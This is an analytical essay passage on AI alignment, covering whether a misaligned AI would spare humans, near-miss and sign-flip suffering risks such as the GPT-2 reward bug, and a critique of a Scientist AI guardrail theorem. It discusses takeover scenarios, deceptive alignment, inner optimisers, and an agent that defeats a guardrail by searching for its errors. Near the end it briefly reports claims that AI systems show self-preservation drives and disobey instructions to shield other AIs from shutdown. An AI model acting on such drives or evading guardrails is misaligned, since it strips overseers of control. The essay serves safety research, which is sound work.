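Even a tiny weight on human survival can be enough for an agent to spare people, because bare survival takes so few resources. Let $w$ be the value the agent puts on human survival, as a fraction of the value it puts on having all the resources, and let $c$ be the share of resources needed to spare people. If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, it spares people whenever $w > c$. With $c$ at one in 120 billion, a weight of one in a billion is 120 times the threshold. The health ministry's agent gave relief of breathlessness a much larger weight, 0.001, but left patients with almost no relief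 because adequate relief took half the budget.

Christiano still puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is conflict between several powerful AIs. If a month's delay would hand half of everything to a rival, $c$ is 0.5 and a tiny weight can't outweigh it. Weak AIs might also kill many people during a takeover because they had no easier way to make themselves safe. Soares expects a single AI to pull ahead quickly, which would keep such fights short. Oddly, this means an AI would give up less by letting humans survive in Soares's scenario than in Christiano's, so their disagreement must be about whether the AI would care in the right way.

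### Would the care reach us?

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but doubts that actual humans would benefit. People who want to preserve nature might, given enough power, remove the parasites and predators, leaving a facsimile of nature. An AI that cared a little about humans might similarly build a facsimile of humanity. Soares thinks that making an AI care a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully.

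Soares and Christiano argued this at more length under a second post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano's claim there concerns a specific kind of care, respect for what existing weak creatures actually want. Humans have at least a little of it, and they are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has seen. In Soares's paraphrase, that one example might justify starting at a 50% probability that an AI would have some too, and arguments about the peculiarities of human evolution might lower that to 10%, but hardly to 0.1%.

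Soares objects that an agent can ruin people by granting their wishes if it gives them power before they have wisdom, for example by letting teenagers commit permanently to their current philosophies. Christiano replies that ordinary kindness is less brittle, because a helper who notices that people dread the help will try something else, and respecting people's preferences usually includes leaving them some autonomy. Another commenter gave a less comfortable example: someone who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens.

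Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that partly loading human values into an AI is different from loading all of them at a low weight. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. Even an AI that picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and devoted a billionth of the universe to it might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. Its other preferences would also interfere, leading it to edit the people it preserved. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many wrong versions of the preference there are, and don't predict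 any of them.

Christiano's arithmetic seems right as far as it goes. Outside a conflict, the resources needed to spare people are a poor reason to expect extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by considering a different error, in which the AI cares about the wrong thing rather than too little about the right one. But the number of wrong things an AI could care about doesn't show that training would make it care about one of them. Several of their examples also require an AI that ignores the protests of the people it is supposedly helping. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing has at least been exposed to the ordinary meaning of "help". But nobody has measured whether a preference for helping people in that sense would survive in a system with the power to rearrange the world, and evidence from a single species is weak.

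Even if Christiano is right, survival is a low bar. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a cosmic tragedy if people kept a billionth of the universe, and Christiano also cares about a flourishing civilisation, not just survival. During the exchange, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them, which is not obviously better.

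### When caring makes things worse

If sparing people takes so few resources that an AI would do it even if only a trillionth of its concern were for them, mistreating them takes few resources too. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering, and thought that a quick death might be preferable to the result. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. The original claim was only that complete indifference is unlikely.

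An agent can do this kind of harm without being cruel. Suppose a patient with severe lung disease will die within days if nobody intervenes. An agent that serves the patient's real interests gives them three good years, worth 0.6 each on a scale where a year of full health is 1 and death is 0, for a total of 1.8. An agent with no interest in patients spends the money elsewhere, and the total is about 0. A third agent values long lives but has learned to ignore distress. It keeps the patient on a ventilator for five years that the patient would rate at −0.3 each, for a total of −1.5. The patient would be better off with the indifferent agent, even though the third agent shares more of the patient's goals.

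Brian Tomasik argues in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering that a near miss, an AI that falls just short of alignment, could be worse than a plainly misaligned one. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason of its own to create creatures that can feel, whereas an AI whose goal is to make happy creatures will create them in enormous numbers, and a small mistake about what happiness requires could leave them depressed, anxious or psychotic. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes the same case, in which the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with creatures whose specified conditions are bad for them because of programming errors or loopholes. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call severe suffering on this scale a suffering risk, or s-risk.

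On Tomasik's account, the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. With no research, AI isn't aimed at human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, and with perfect research it hits them. In a toy model of this curve, let $t$ be both the chance that an AI cares about creatures like us at all and the chance that an AI which does care gets their welfare right. The probability of a near miss is then $t(1-t)$, which is zero at both ends and peaks at 25% at $t = 1/2$.

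Now score a good future as 1, an indifferent AI as 0 and a near miss as $-m$. The expected value is

$$t^2 - m\,t(1-t),$$

which is negative until $t$ passes $m/(1+m)$. If a near miss is a tenth as bad as a good future is good, partial alignment beats indifference once $t$ is above 9%. If the two are equal in size, $t$ has to exceed 50%, and if a near miss is ten times as bad, 91%. People who give suffering much more weight than happiness will choose a large $m$, so two people who agree on all the probabilities can disagree about whether half-finished alignment is an improvement.

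The zero for the indifferent AI is generous. Gloor points out that such an AI might create suffering as a by-product, for example in worker programs that can feel pain or in detailed simulations of evolution. Tomasik adds that a near-miss AI might know enough about human values to avoid the very worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer creatures that can feel than an aligned one would. In a parable by Soares, reprinted in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an AI with vaguely human drives kills everyone and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody experiences, so nothing suffers after the killing stops.

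Tomasik is unsure whether near misses cause more suffering overall than other outcomes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* judges the worst outcomes of this sort to be much less likely than human extinction. A near miss can be worse than a wide miss, and the patient on the ventilator shows how. But nobody has enough evidence about what nearly aligned agents get wrong to claim that it usually is.

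### The flipped sign

The most extreme case in Tomasik's essay is an AI that represents human values perfectly but, through some error, minimises them. Tomasik calls it a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Suppose the future will otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering can remove at most that millionth. If an error that reversed the goal would produce the maximum instead, the goal is harmful in expectation when the chance of that error is more than one in a million. The possible harm far exceeds the possible benefit because suffering is rare compared with what is possible. Someone who wants more paperclips has little to fear from a reversed goal, since there are few paperclips to lose. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern about suffering does harm overall.

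A small version of this error has happened. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe it in a short subsection near the end. The team, at OpenAI, was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, with raters picking the best of four continuations, and GPT-2 learned to maximise

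$$R = r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, and $\rho$ is the probability the original model gives it. Raters judged only the style, and the team relied on the second term, the usual penalty for straying from the original model, to keep the text coherent.

While tidying up the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward $R$ and also the sign of the penalty within it. The reported behaviour fits an objective of $-r - \beta \ln(\pi/\rho)$, in which the two reversals cancel for the penalty and only the score is reversed. The model was therefore rewarded for fluent text that people would hate. If the bug had reversed only the sign of $R$, the penalty would have become a bonus for unnatural text, and the model would have produced gibberish. Raters had been told to give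 very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much reversing the sign of the reward can change a model's output. The policy that maximises $R$ gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the original model writes something explicit once in a thousand times, the reward model scores it at −5 and everything else at 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The policy that maximises $R$ then writes explicit text about once in 22 million times if the sign of $r$ is correct, and 96% of the time if it is reversed.

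OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only once training had finished. It suggests that a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let any rater halt the training. This suggestion implies that raters were looking at the output as it got worse and had no way to stop the training.

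The incident shows that one small edit can turn a training process that works well into one that produces, in OpenAI's phrase, "maximally bad output". The raters' honest work gave the model its target, and the penalty meant to keep the model sensible kept it fluent. With a worse reward model or no penalty, the result would have been less offensive.

The reversed GPT-2 model is weaker evidence about almost aligned agents. Its goal was close to the intended one in the code, but as a set of preferences it was the exact opposite, so the model was "almost aligned" only in a programmer's sense. A bug caused the error, not a model learning human preferences slightly wrongly. GPT-2 also had no power to use and no means of resisting correction, and anyone who read a few samples could see that something had gone wrong. Tomasik's one-in-a-million calculation also needs a rate, which one anecdote can't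 provide.

### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the online reference Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes that designers keep an AI's design far from any that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises $V$, an exact statement of human values, is very close in design to one that maximises $-V$. A blackmailer could also learn from $V$ what to threaten.

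Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy to an AI's goal fails to protect against a sign flip. The decoy is a harmless event that the AI regards as the worst thing possible, such as a sheet of paper with a certain string of characters on it. If the sign flips, the AI is supposed to cover the universe in these sheets. But the AI could work out that the event would never happen unless its own goal singled it out, so it would have a reason to leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

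The deeper solution is to build early systems that never contain a full description of what people value. Such a system would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators had not approved. If people label examples for it, they should give death and anything worse than death the same label. Reversing the system's goal could still kill everyone, but wouldn't point it towards anything worse. Yudkowsky thinks designers can't keep any powerful system far from ordinary catastrophes, but can keep it far from the worst outcomes, which are small targets.

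Christiano's argument would support nearly the opposite recommendation. A system with no detailed picture of human welfare is hard to turn into a torturer, but it also has less of the stray concern for people that might lead it to spare them. Which consideration matters more depends on how likely each failure is and on the value of $m$.

Gloor asks how to make the outcome less bad if things go wrong. A utopia requires the right people to build the AI, choose the right values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical traps, all at once. Avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, and people with very different moral views could support it. Gloor's proposals include a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one fails its safety checks, and solving the problems behind the worst near misses first. In the toy model, the second proposal means that the two chances no longer rise together.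 If researchers can make an AI 99% likely to get welfare right before they make it care about creatures at all, the probability of a near miss never exceeds 1%.

### Can a predictor nearly miss?

A predictor such as a Scientist AI has no goals to get nearly right, and its designers aren't steering it towards human values, so nothing in its training should make its errors cluster around those values. But Yudkowsky also warns against building early systems that infer human values in general, because whatever can identify the best outcomes can also identify the worst. A Scientist AI fails this half of his test by design, since its guardrail needs much of that knowledge to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm.

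An honest predictor has no tendency to seek out the outcomes it can describe. Reversing the sign of its training objective would teach it to give low probabilities to true statements, and it would fail the first question with a known answer. A reversed sign in the guardrail is more worrying. The guardrail would record an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2% as a change of −0.70 in the log-odds instead of +0.70, and the scaffold would release it. Ordinary answers barely change the risk and would pass either way, so daily use might not reveal the mistake, though a test with one dangerous question would. Even with the sign reversed, the system would give a dangerous answer only if somebody asked for it.

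The closest match to the OpenAI incident is a scaffold that uses the predictor to choose actions. Suppose it has three plans for the lung clinics, with predicted chances of serious harm of 1%, 5% and 90%, and a programmer reverses the comparison. The scaffold then picks the third plan, and a more accurate predictor makes it pick the worst plan more reliably. The whole system is now an agent, and it is dangerous because the predictor is honest. The faulty comparison is at least in a few lines of ordinary code that people can read and test, unlike a goal spread across the weights of a network.

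Yudkowsky's advice to give death and worse fates a single label is awkward to apply to a guardrail. Its designers may want a stricter threshold for the worst events, which requires listing those events. One broad category of harm would keep that list out of the scaffold, but the guardrail would then treat a very bad outcome and the worst possible one alike. The predictor would be able to distinguish the two in either case.

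## How likely is an imperfect predictor to be a dangerous one?

Even if programmers make no mistake in the scaffold, a predictor could become dangerous because training might give the predictor itself a goal. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the network should have no goals at the start of training, because random weights are very unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices needed to pursue a goal in a complex world. They argue that the target of training, the Bayesian posterior, has no goals either. But no training run reaches the posterior exactly, so every real predictor is somewhere between the two, and the network could pick up a goal there.

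The main theorem of the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an upper limit on the probability that the network is dangerous at any given step of training.

### The theorem and its proof

The designers first choose a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. They then compare two ways of deploying a predictor $Q$. In one, the guardrail releases every answer that passes its check. In the other, the system never answers anything. The residual risk of $Q$ is the amount by which answering raises the log-odds of harm:

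$$a_H(Q) = \max\{0,\ \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded answers}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{silence})\},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ stands for the log-odds. A predictor is dangerous if its residual risk exceeds a threshold $A_{\text{safe}}$, which the designers also choose. If harm has a 1% chance under silence and the threshold is 1, a predictor is dangerous when its answers raise that chance above about 2.7%. These probabilities come from the posterior $P_n$, so a predictor that shares the posterior's blind spots can count as safe.

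Training minimises a loss that is zero only for the posterior. Bengio and colleagues cut the range of possible losses into narrow slices of equal width. A loss band is the set of all predictors whose loss falls in one slice, so predictors in the same band are roughly equally inaccurate overall. Comparing predictors within a band matters because a random network is harmless mainly through ignorance, so its harmlessness is no reason to trust an accurate predictor.

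The theorem uses two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the dangerous share of the worst band. Suppose random initialisation happens to produce a predictor in a certain band. The probability that this predictor is dangerous is the band's dangerous share, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share in any band.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits what training can add. At no step does training multiply the dangerous share of any band by more than this factor.

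The theorem states that at every training step, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$. To prove it, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of dangerous predictors, $B$ a band, $\nu_0$ the distribution of predictors at initialisation and $\nu_t$ the distribution at step $t$. Then

$$\nu_t(\mathcal{A}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal{A} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}.$$

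The equality on the left splits the probability by band. The two inequalities apply the definitions of $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$, and the band probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose there are three bands with dangerous shares of one, three and two in a million at initialisation, and training raises no share more than tenfold. Whichever band the trained network ends up in, the chance that it is dangerous is at most 30 in a million.

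The proof is simple algebra, and all the substantive claims are in the premises. The theorem formally requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is an easy condition to meet. If every band starts with a dangerous share of one in a million, a factor of a million allows even a training process that produces only dangerous predictors. The bound is then 1, which every probability satisfies. The theorem is informative only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is far smaller than $1/R_{\text{shell}}$.

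The bound is also the same for every band, so it doesn't show that predictors become safer as their loss falls. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public statement that accompanied the paper, says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That claim requires the separate argument that dishonesty reduces accuracy.

### Why dangerous errors might be extremely rare

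Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that one ordinary mistake is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a predictor has to underestimate danger many times or by a very large amount, and its errors must all support the same harmful course of events. Most errors don't combine in this way. For example, being slightly wrong about rainfall, steel prices and the dose of a harmless drug doesn't bring a predictor any closer to helping anything escape.

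They illustrate this with a predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were well at the start. This would probably take a long series of replies that each leave a user a little more vulnerable and that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. Suppose 100 users each receive 100 critical replies, so the guardrail makes 10,000 critical judgements, and 1 in 100 predictors in a band gets any particular judgement wrong. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors in the band that make all 10,000 errors is $(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

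The resulting probability depends on how many errors the harm requires. It would be 1 in 1,000,000 if the harm took three errors but 1 in 100 if it took only one, so the theorem would be little reassurance in a case such as a single request for a nerve agent recipe.

The paper's appendix replaces the independent errors with geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, roughly one for each question, and supposes that the predictors in a band are spread evenly over all directions. Only $m$ of the dimensions matter for the harm. Let $v$ be the share of a predictor's total squared error that lies in those $m$ dimensions. The average of $v$ is $m/d$, and the probability that it reaches a cutoff $c$ above this average is at most

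$$\exp\left[-\frac{d}{2}\left(c \ln\frac{c}{m/d} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-m/d}\right)\right].$$

Suppose there are a million dimensions, 100 of them are relevant to the harm, and the cutoff is 0.01. On average, those 100 dimensions contain 0.01% of the squared error. A dangerous predictor must have at least 1% of its squared error there, a hundred times the average. The expression in round brackets is then 0.0362, and multiplying it by 500,000 gives a bound of about $e^{-18{,}100}$, or $10^{-7{,}861}$.

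The bound depends heavily on the cutoff for danger. It would be about four in a billion if the cutoff were twice the average share of error, and 39% if the cutoff were 1.2 times the average. Bengio and colleagues don't derive the cutoff for any actual harm.

The full formula adds three corrections to the exponent. The first allows for many different patterns of error that could each cause the harm. The second allows for an uneven distribution at initialisation. This unevenness could reduce the risk, because a network that starts by answering about 50% to everything is far from the confident denials of danger that a harmful plan depends on. The third allows for training, because the optimiser responds to features of the network, such as its gradients (how the loss would change with each weight), and these might happen to be more common in dangerous predictors.

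Bengio and colleagues expect the corrections for training and for the number of patterns to grow with the number of harm-relevant dimensions, not with all million dimensions. They expect this for training because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it can make dangerous predictors more likely only by accident. If all three corrections were as large as 1,000, the exponent would still be −15,100. Moderate mistakes in the corrections would therefore make no practical difference, but a mistake about the geometry could.

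### Errors with a common cause

The chatbot calculation multiplies the chances of 10,000 errors as if they were independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that the figures are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whatever the reason.

A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent. Networks can answer new questions because they use the same internal features for many questions, so one bad feature can make many answers wrong. For example, a network that treats calm, clinical language as a sign of safety might approve every harmful reply written that way, to all 100 users. If one predictor in a million has this feature, and the feature is enough to cause the harm, then $R_{\text{shell}}$ is at least $10^{-6}$, regardless of the estimate that assumes independence.

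Measuring how often predictors make each error would not be enough to tell what share of them are dangerous. With an error rate of 1 in 100 for each judgement, the dangerous share could be $10^{-20{,}000}$, or it could be 1% if the same predictors make all the errors. The difference affects how much one has to assume about training. With a share of $10^{-20{,}000}$, the bound is tiny for almost any value of $C_{\text{bad}}$. With a share of $10^{-6}$, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000 gives a bound of one in a thousand, but a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of a million gives a bound of 1, which rules nothing out.

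If most calm, clinical text in the data is harmless, treating calm language as safe is an easy way to reduce the loss, and many training runs may produce a feature that does this. Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, because training rewards the feature for its accuracy and the harm is a side effect.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misreading of this kind should conflict with the rest of what the predictor learns. The objective penalises inconsistent answers, so a danger should get about the same probability whether the question describes it soothingly or bluntly. This is a good reason to expect crude features to fade as the loss falls, but it doesn't provide a number, and they acknowledge that nobody has formally established a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ for any specific scenario.

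The objection is also stronger for some harms than for others. A crude feature can repeat the same mistake thousands of times until the damage adds up, as in the chatbot case. Escaping human oversight would require errors that suit each new obstacle, which a bias towards calm language is unlikely to produce.

### Errors that barely affect the loss

The geometric formula assumes that equal errors in any two dimensions add equally to the loss. Suppose the loss gives squared errors in the 100 harm-relevant dimensions a hundredth of the usual weight. Predictors with the same loss can then have squared errors 100 times as large in those dimensions, which will contain about 1% of the total squared error on average. If the predictors are spread evenly once each dimension is rescaled according to its weight, about 45% of the band exceeds the cutoff of 0.01, compared with at most $e^{-18{,}100}$ with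 equal weights.

Bengio and colleagues recognise that the sparsity can collapse if harm-relevant errors lie in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Their design therefore requires training to give at least a set minimum of its total weight to the kinds of question the guardrail asks about harm.

Even if questions about harm as a whole get a minimum share of the training weight, a predictor can get some of them badly wrong while barely raising its average loss. Suppose these questions get 1% of the weight, spread evenly over a billion questions, and a harmful plan depends on 10,000 of them. Those 10,000 questions get one ten-millionth of the total weight. If the posterior gives a 20% chance of harm on each and the predictor answers 0.1%, the error adds 0.88 to the usual logarithmic loss on each question, but only 0.00000009 to the average loss.

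However, it is hard for a network to be wrong about those 10,000 questions and right about millions of similar ones. A simple shared feature tends to cause errors across the whole family of questions, which noticeably raises the loss. Errors confined to a few questions add little to the loss, but the network needs some way to distinguish those questions from the rest. This is probably the best informal argument for the theorem's premises. It would fail for a feature that is both simple and selective, such as one that responds to dates after the system's release, which are missing from the training data.

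### Optimisers inside the network

A more worrying shared cause is an inner optimiser, a process inside a trained network that searches for outputs to serve an objective of its own. It wouldn't have to store 10,000 separate errors, because it could work out each one from a single goal as questions arrive, much as a chess program calculates moves in new positions. Unlike the bias towards calm language, it could adapt to new obstacles.

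Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor has to make a structured pattern of errors, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or an ordinary flaw, and they argue that such patterns are rare in every band. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

The theorem covers predictors with inner optimisers, since it counts every dangerous predictor regardless of cause. But $R_{\text{shell}}$ was expected to be small because thousands of errors would have to line up by chance, and an optimiser would line them up systematically. Estimating $R_{\text{shell}}$ therefore requires knowing how common optimisers with harmful goals are among accurate predictors. Counting errors doesn't measure this, and sampling random networks is impractical because almost none of them are accurate.

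A network may also have beliefs that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call uncovering them "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI partly addresses this problem with explicit explanations. Suppose the guardrail queries the predictor about whether publishing a dosing guide for the lung drug would lead to overdoses. The explanation might give a 50% chance that patients use the guide without a doctor, and a 40% chance of overdoses if they do, so the overall risk is at least 20%. To report 1% instead, the predictor would have to falsify one of the steps, and the same steps come up in many other questions, where false figures raise the loss. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect explicit reasoning to make hidden goals easier to find.

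This protection covers only beliefs that the system can express in statements. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could also contain beliefs it can't express, and that an inner optimiser might produce coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety. They again reply that the steering would need a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare and hard to produce. Their replies to the objections about shared features, inner optimisers and unexpressed beliefs therefore all depend on the same unproven premise.

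### Does training remove a residual drive?

The theorem limits how often dangerous predictors arise, but training should also weaken any drive that makes a predictor less accurate. Suppose the posterior for the lung drug is 0.62 and a drive raises the answer to 0.66. Under the logarithmic loss, this adds about 0.0035 to the loss, so training on similar questions moves the answer back towards 0.62. The drive might make later predictions easier, for example by making the ministry more predictable, but consequence-invariant training doesn't reward the drive for that.

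The pressure weakens as the drive does. Pushing the answer to 0.64 instead of 0.66 halves the error and cuts the penalty by about three quarters, to 0.0009. A drive that acts on one question in a million adds almost nothing to the average penalty. This argument therefore gives reason to expect drives to be weak or rarely active, not absent.

It also doesn't rule out a drive that has no effect during training. In a scenario called deceptive alignment, an inner optimiser recognises that it is in training, gives accurate answers so that training won't change it, and pursues its own goal after release. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against this possibility for networks that learn to predict what a person would do. Cohen also co-authored the 2026 theorem.

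They point out that such a network must contain a part that works out the right answer, plus an optimiser whose only job during training is to approve that answer. Something constant could do that job, so training should replace the optimiser with it or reuse the optimiser's weights for something that improves accuracy. The optimiser can't easily protect itself, because its only real choice is whether to approve the answer, and this gives it very little control over how training changes its many weights.

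The same weights might do both jobs. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a song. If developers stop training it on songs, it will get worse at identifying artists as its weights adapt further to pictures. Likewise, weights that help to compute the right answer should gradually lose their second function. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are designed.

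Another gap is that an unused optimiser weakens only if something changes its weights. Suppose it approves answers through a gate whose value runs from 0 to 1 along the usual S-shaped curve. When the gate is at 0.999999, the slope of the curve is about a millionth, so hardly any of the training signal reaches the optimiser. Other common practices, such as steadily shrinking all weights, would still weaken it, but perhaps slowly.

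It is also unclear how a deceptive optimiser would arise. Training changes networks gradually, so a skilled deceiver would normally develop from a clumsy one, which would sometimes mistake training for real use, distort an answer and lose accuracy. A network that behaves well only in training could do anything afterwards, including crash, so we need a reason to expect it to pursue goals competently. People who worry about deception argue that planning helps with hard predictions, so training may produce a planner simply because it predicts better, and the planner may only later become capable enough to understand its situation. Until then, it would behave like a harmless predictor.

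Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument that they trace to Yudkowsky. In this version, a good predictor has to decide which lines of thought to pursue. Those decisions serve the goal of accuracy, and a system could serve that goal best by taking control of the world. They reply that in all the data available to the part making these decisions, the decisions have affected only the predictor's own computation. A model of the world in which the effects stop there fits all of that data, and is much simpler than one in which the decisions also affect the rest of the Earth through a computer.

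This reply may be weaker for a Scientist AI than for the systems Cohen and Hutter had in mind. A Scientist AI has to learn how its released answers affect the world to forecast self-fulfilling predictions, and its developers may add small examples of these effects to the training data. So it already has part of the more complicated model. Knowing about these effects is different from caring about them, but the simplicity argument no longer separates the two as clearly.

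### Is a system that imitates people safe?

Cohen and Hutter make a broader argument about imitation learning, in which a system learns to do what people would do in the same situation. An imitator is also a predictor, but it predicts a person with goals instead of matching a disinterested posterior. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

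Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. David Krueger, for example, argues that an imitator might learn the rule "achieve this goal optimally" because it is simpler than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that no person in the data takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task, and that a system clever enough to do so would be clever enough to notice this. Gwern Branwen argues that an imitator might come to believe it is writing a story about an AI takeover and act the story out. But human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation wouldn't contain a plan that works.

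Christiano argued that a predictor considering many explanations of its data might give significant probability to one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, waiting for the right moment to insert a harmful "mistake". Cohen and Hutter reply that those beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. An explanation that picks from the same range directly, without the beings, is simpler, so a predictor should give it more probability. Bengio and colleagues add that if the Scientist AI's posterior did favour an explanation with a malicious agent in it, the predictor would predict harm from that agent, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

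The historical record is weaker evidence than it appears because no one has ever had the opportunity to take total control. We can only extrapolate what a person would do with that much power, and some people might plausibly use it to rule everyone else. This objection weakens Cohen and Hutter's point about control more than their point about extinction, since a tyrant usually wants subjects.

Their argument is also compatible with imitators that have dangerous drives. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in the April 2026 interview that AI systems inherit a drive for self-preservation from imitating people, and that some also disobey instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. People have these drives and have not destroyed humanity, but they have only human abilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the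 people imitated. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues disagrees, because a system that learns from almost everything people have written has broader knowledge than any individual. It can also run fast searches, write its own tools and possibly copy itself.

One idealised imitator has a formal guarantee that doesn't depend on dangerous predictors being rare. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and asks the human for help with the remaining probability. If its plausible models of a doctor give prescribing a drug a probability of 50% to 70% and waiting 30% to 50%, it could prescribe 50% of the time, wait 30% of the time and ask the doctor the remaining 20%. For any event that would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout, the theorem limits how likely it can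 be with the imitator acting instead. The requests for help also quickly become rarer.

This kind of imitator handles imperfection by asking the human when it is unsure, whereas the argument for the Scientist AI relies on harmful errors being uncoordinated. But the imitator's guarantee applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, not to a neural network. It also takes the human's behaviour as the standard of safety, so imitation would not be enough for a ministry that wants better forecasts than its own experts can make.

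### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero says its safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. The 2026 paper excludes deliberate misuse, honest and uncoordinated mistakes, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, questions designed to fool the system, rigged data or priors, and groups of interacting predictors. It also assumes that the posterior's own guarded answers would be safe enough over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from each answer passing the guardrail.

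The exclusion of agents matters in the chatbot example. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 100 harmful replies, and its errors are independent. A chatbot that isn't looking for these errors will almost never get 10,000 harmful replies through in a row. But if the chatbot can try 2,000 versions of each reply, the chance that none of them passes is about two in a billion, so it will almost certainly get all 10,000 replies through. The predictor's errors no longer have to be coordinated, because the chatbot can search for them, and almost every predictor in the band becomes dangerous in that deployment.

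Bengio raised this problem in the same interview with 80,000 Hours. Neural networks will always make mistakes, and an agent much smarter than its guardrail could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes. His proposed remedies include having the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the system can reject questions it can't answer reliably. They also include training the agent with a modified version of the same method.

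Using the usual KL penalty to keep an agent close to a predictor is not a reliable alternative. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty can fail to control an advanced agent when the reference policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Bengio also co-wrote this paper.

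## What turns a predictor's weak drives into real harm?

Training should keep any drive in a predictor weak, because a strong one would make its predictions less accurate. The harm a weak drive does depends on how people use the predictor. A 0.1 percentage point shift in a single forecast about the lung drug makes no practical difference, but a shift that small can make a large difference if a million decisions depend on such forecasts, if the forecasts change what happens, or if a program searches through them for the best plan.

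### A small lean in a million decisions

Suppose doctors consult the predictor about a million patients for whom the new lung drug and an older rival look equally good, and each patient has an even chance of getting either. If the predictor raises each patient's chance of getting the new drug by 0.1 percentage points, about 1,000 more patients will get it. If each shift is instead equally likely to favour either drug, the shifts mostly cancel and the net change is typically about one patient (0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1).

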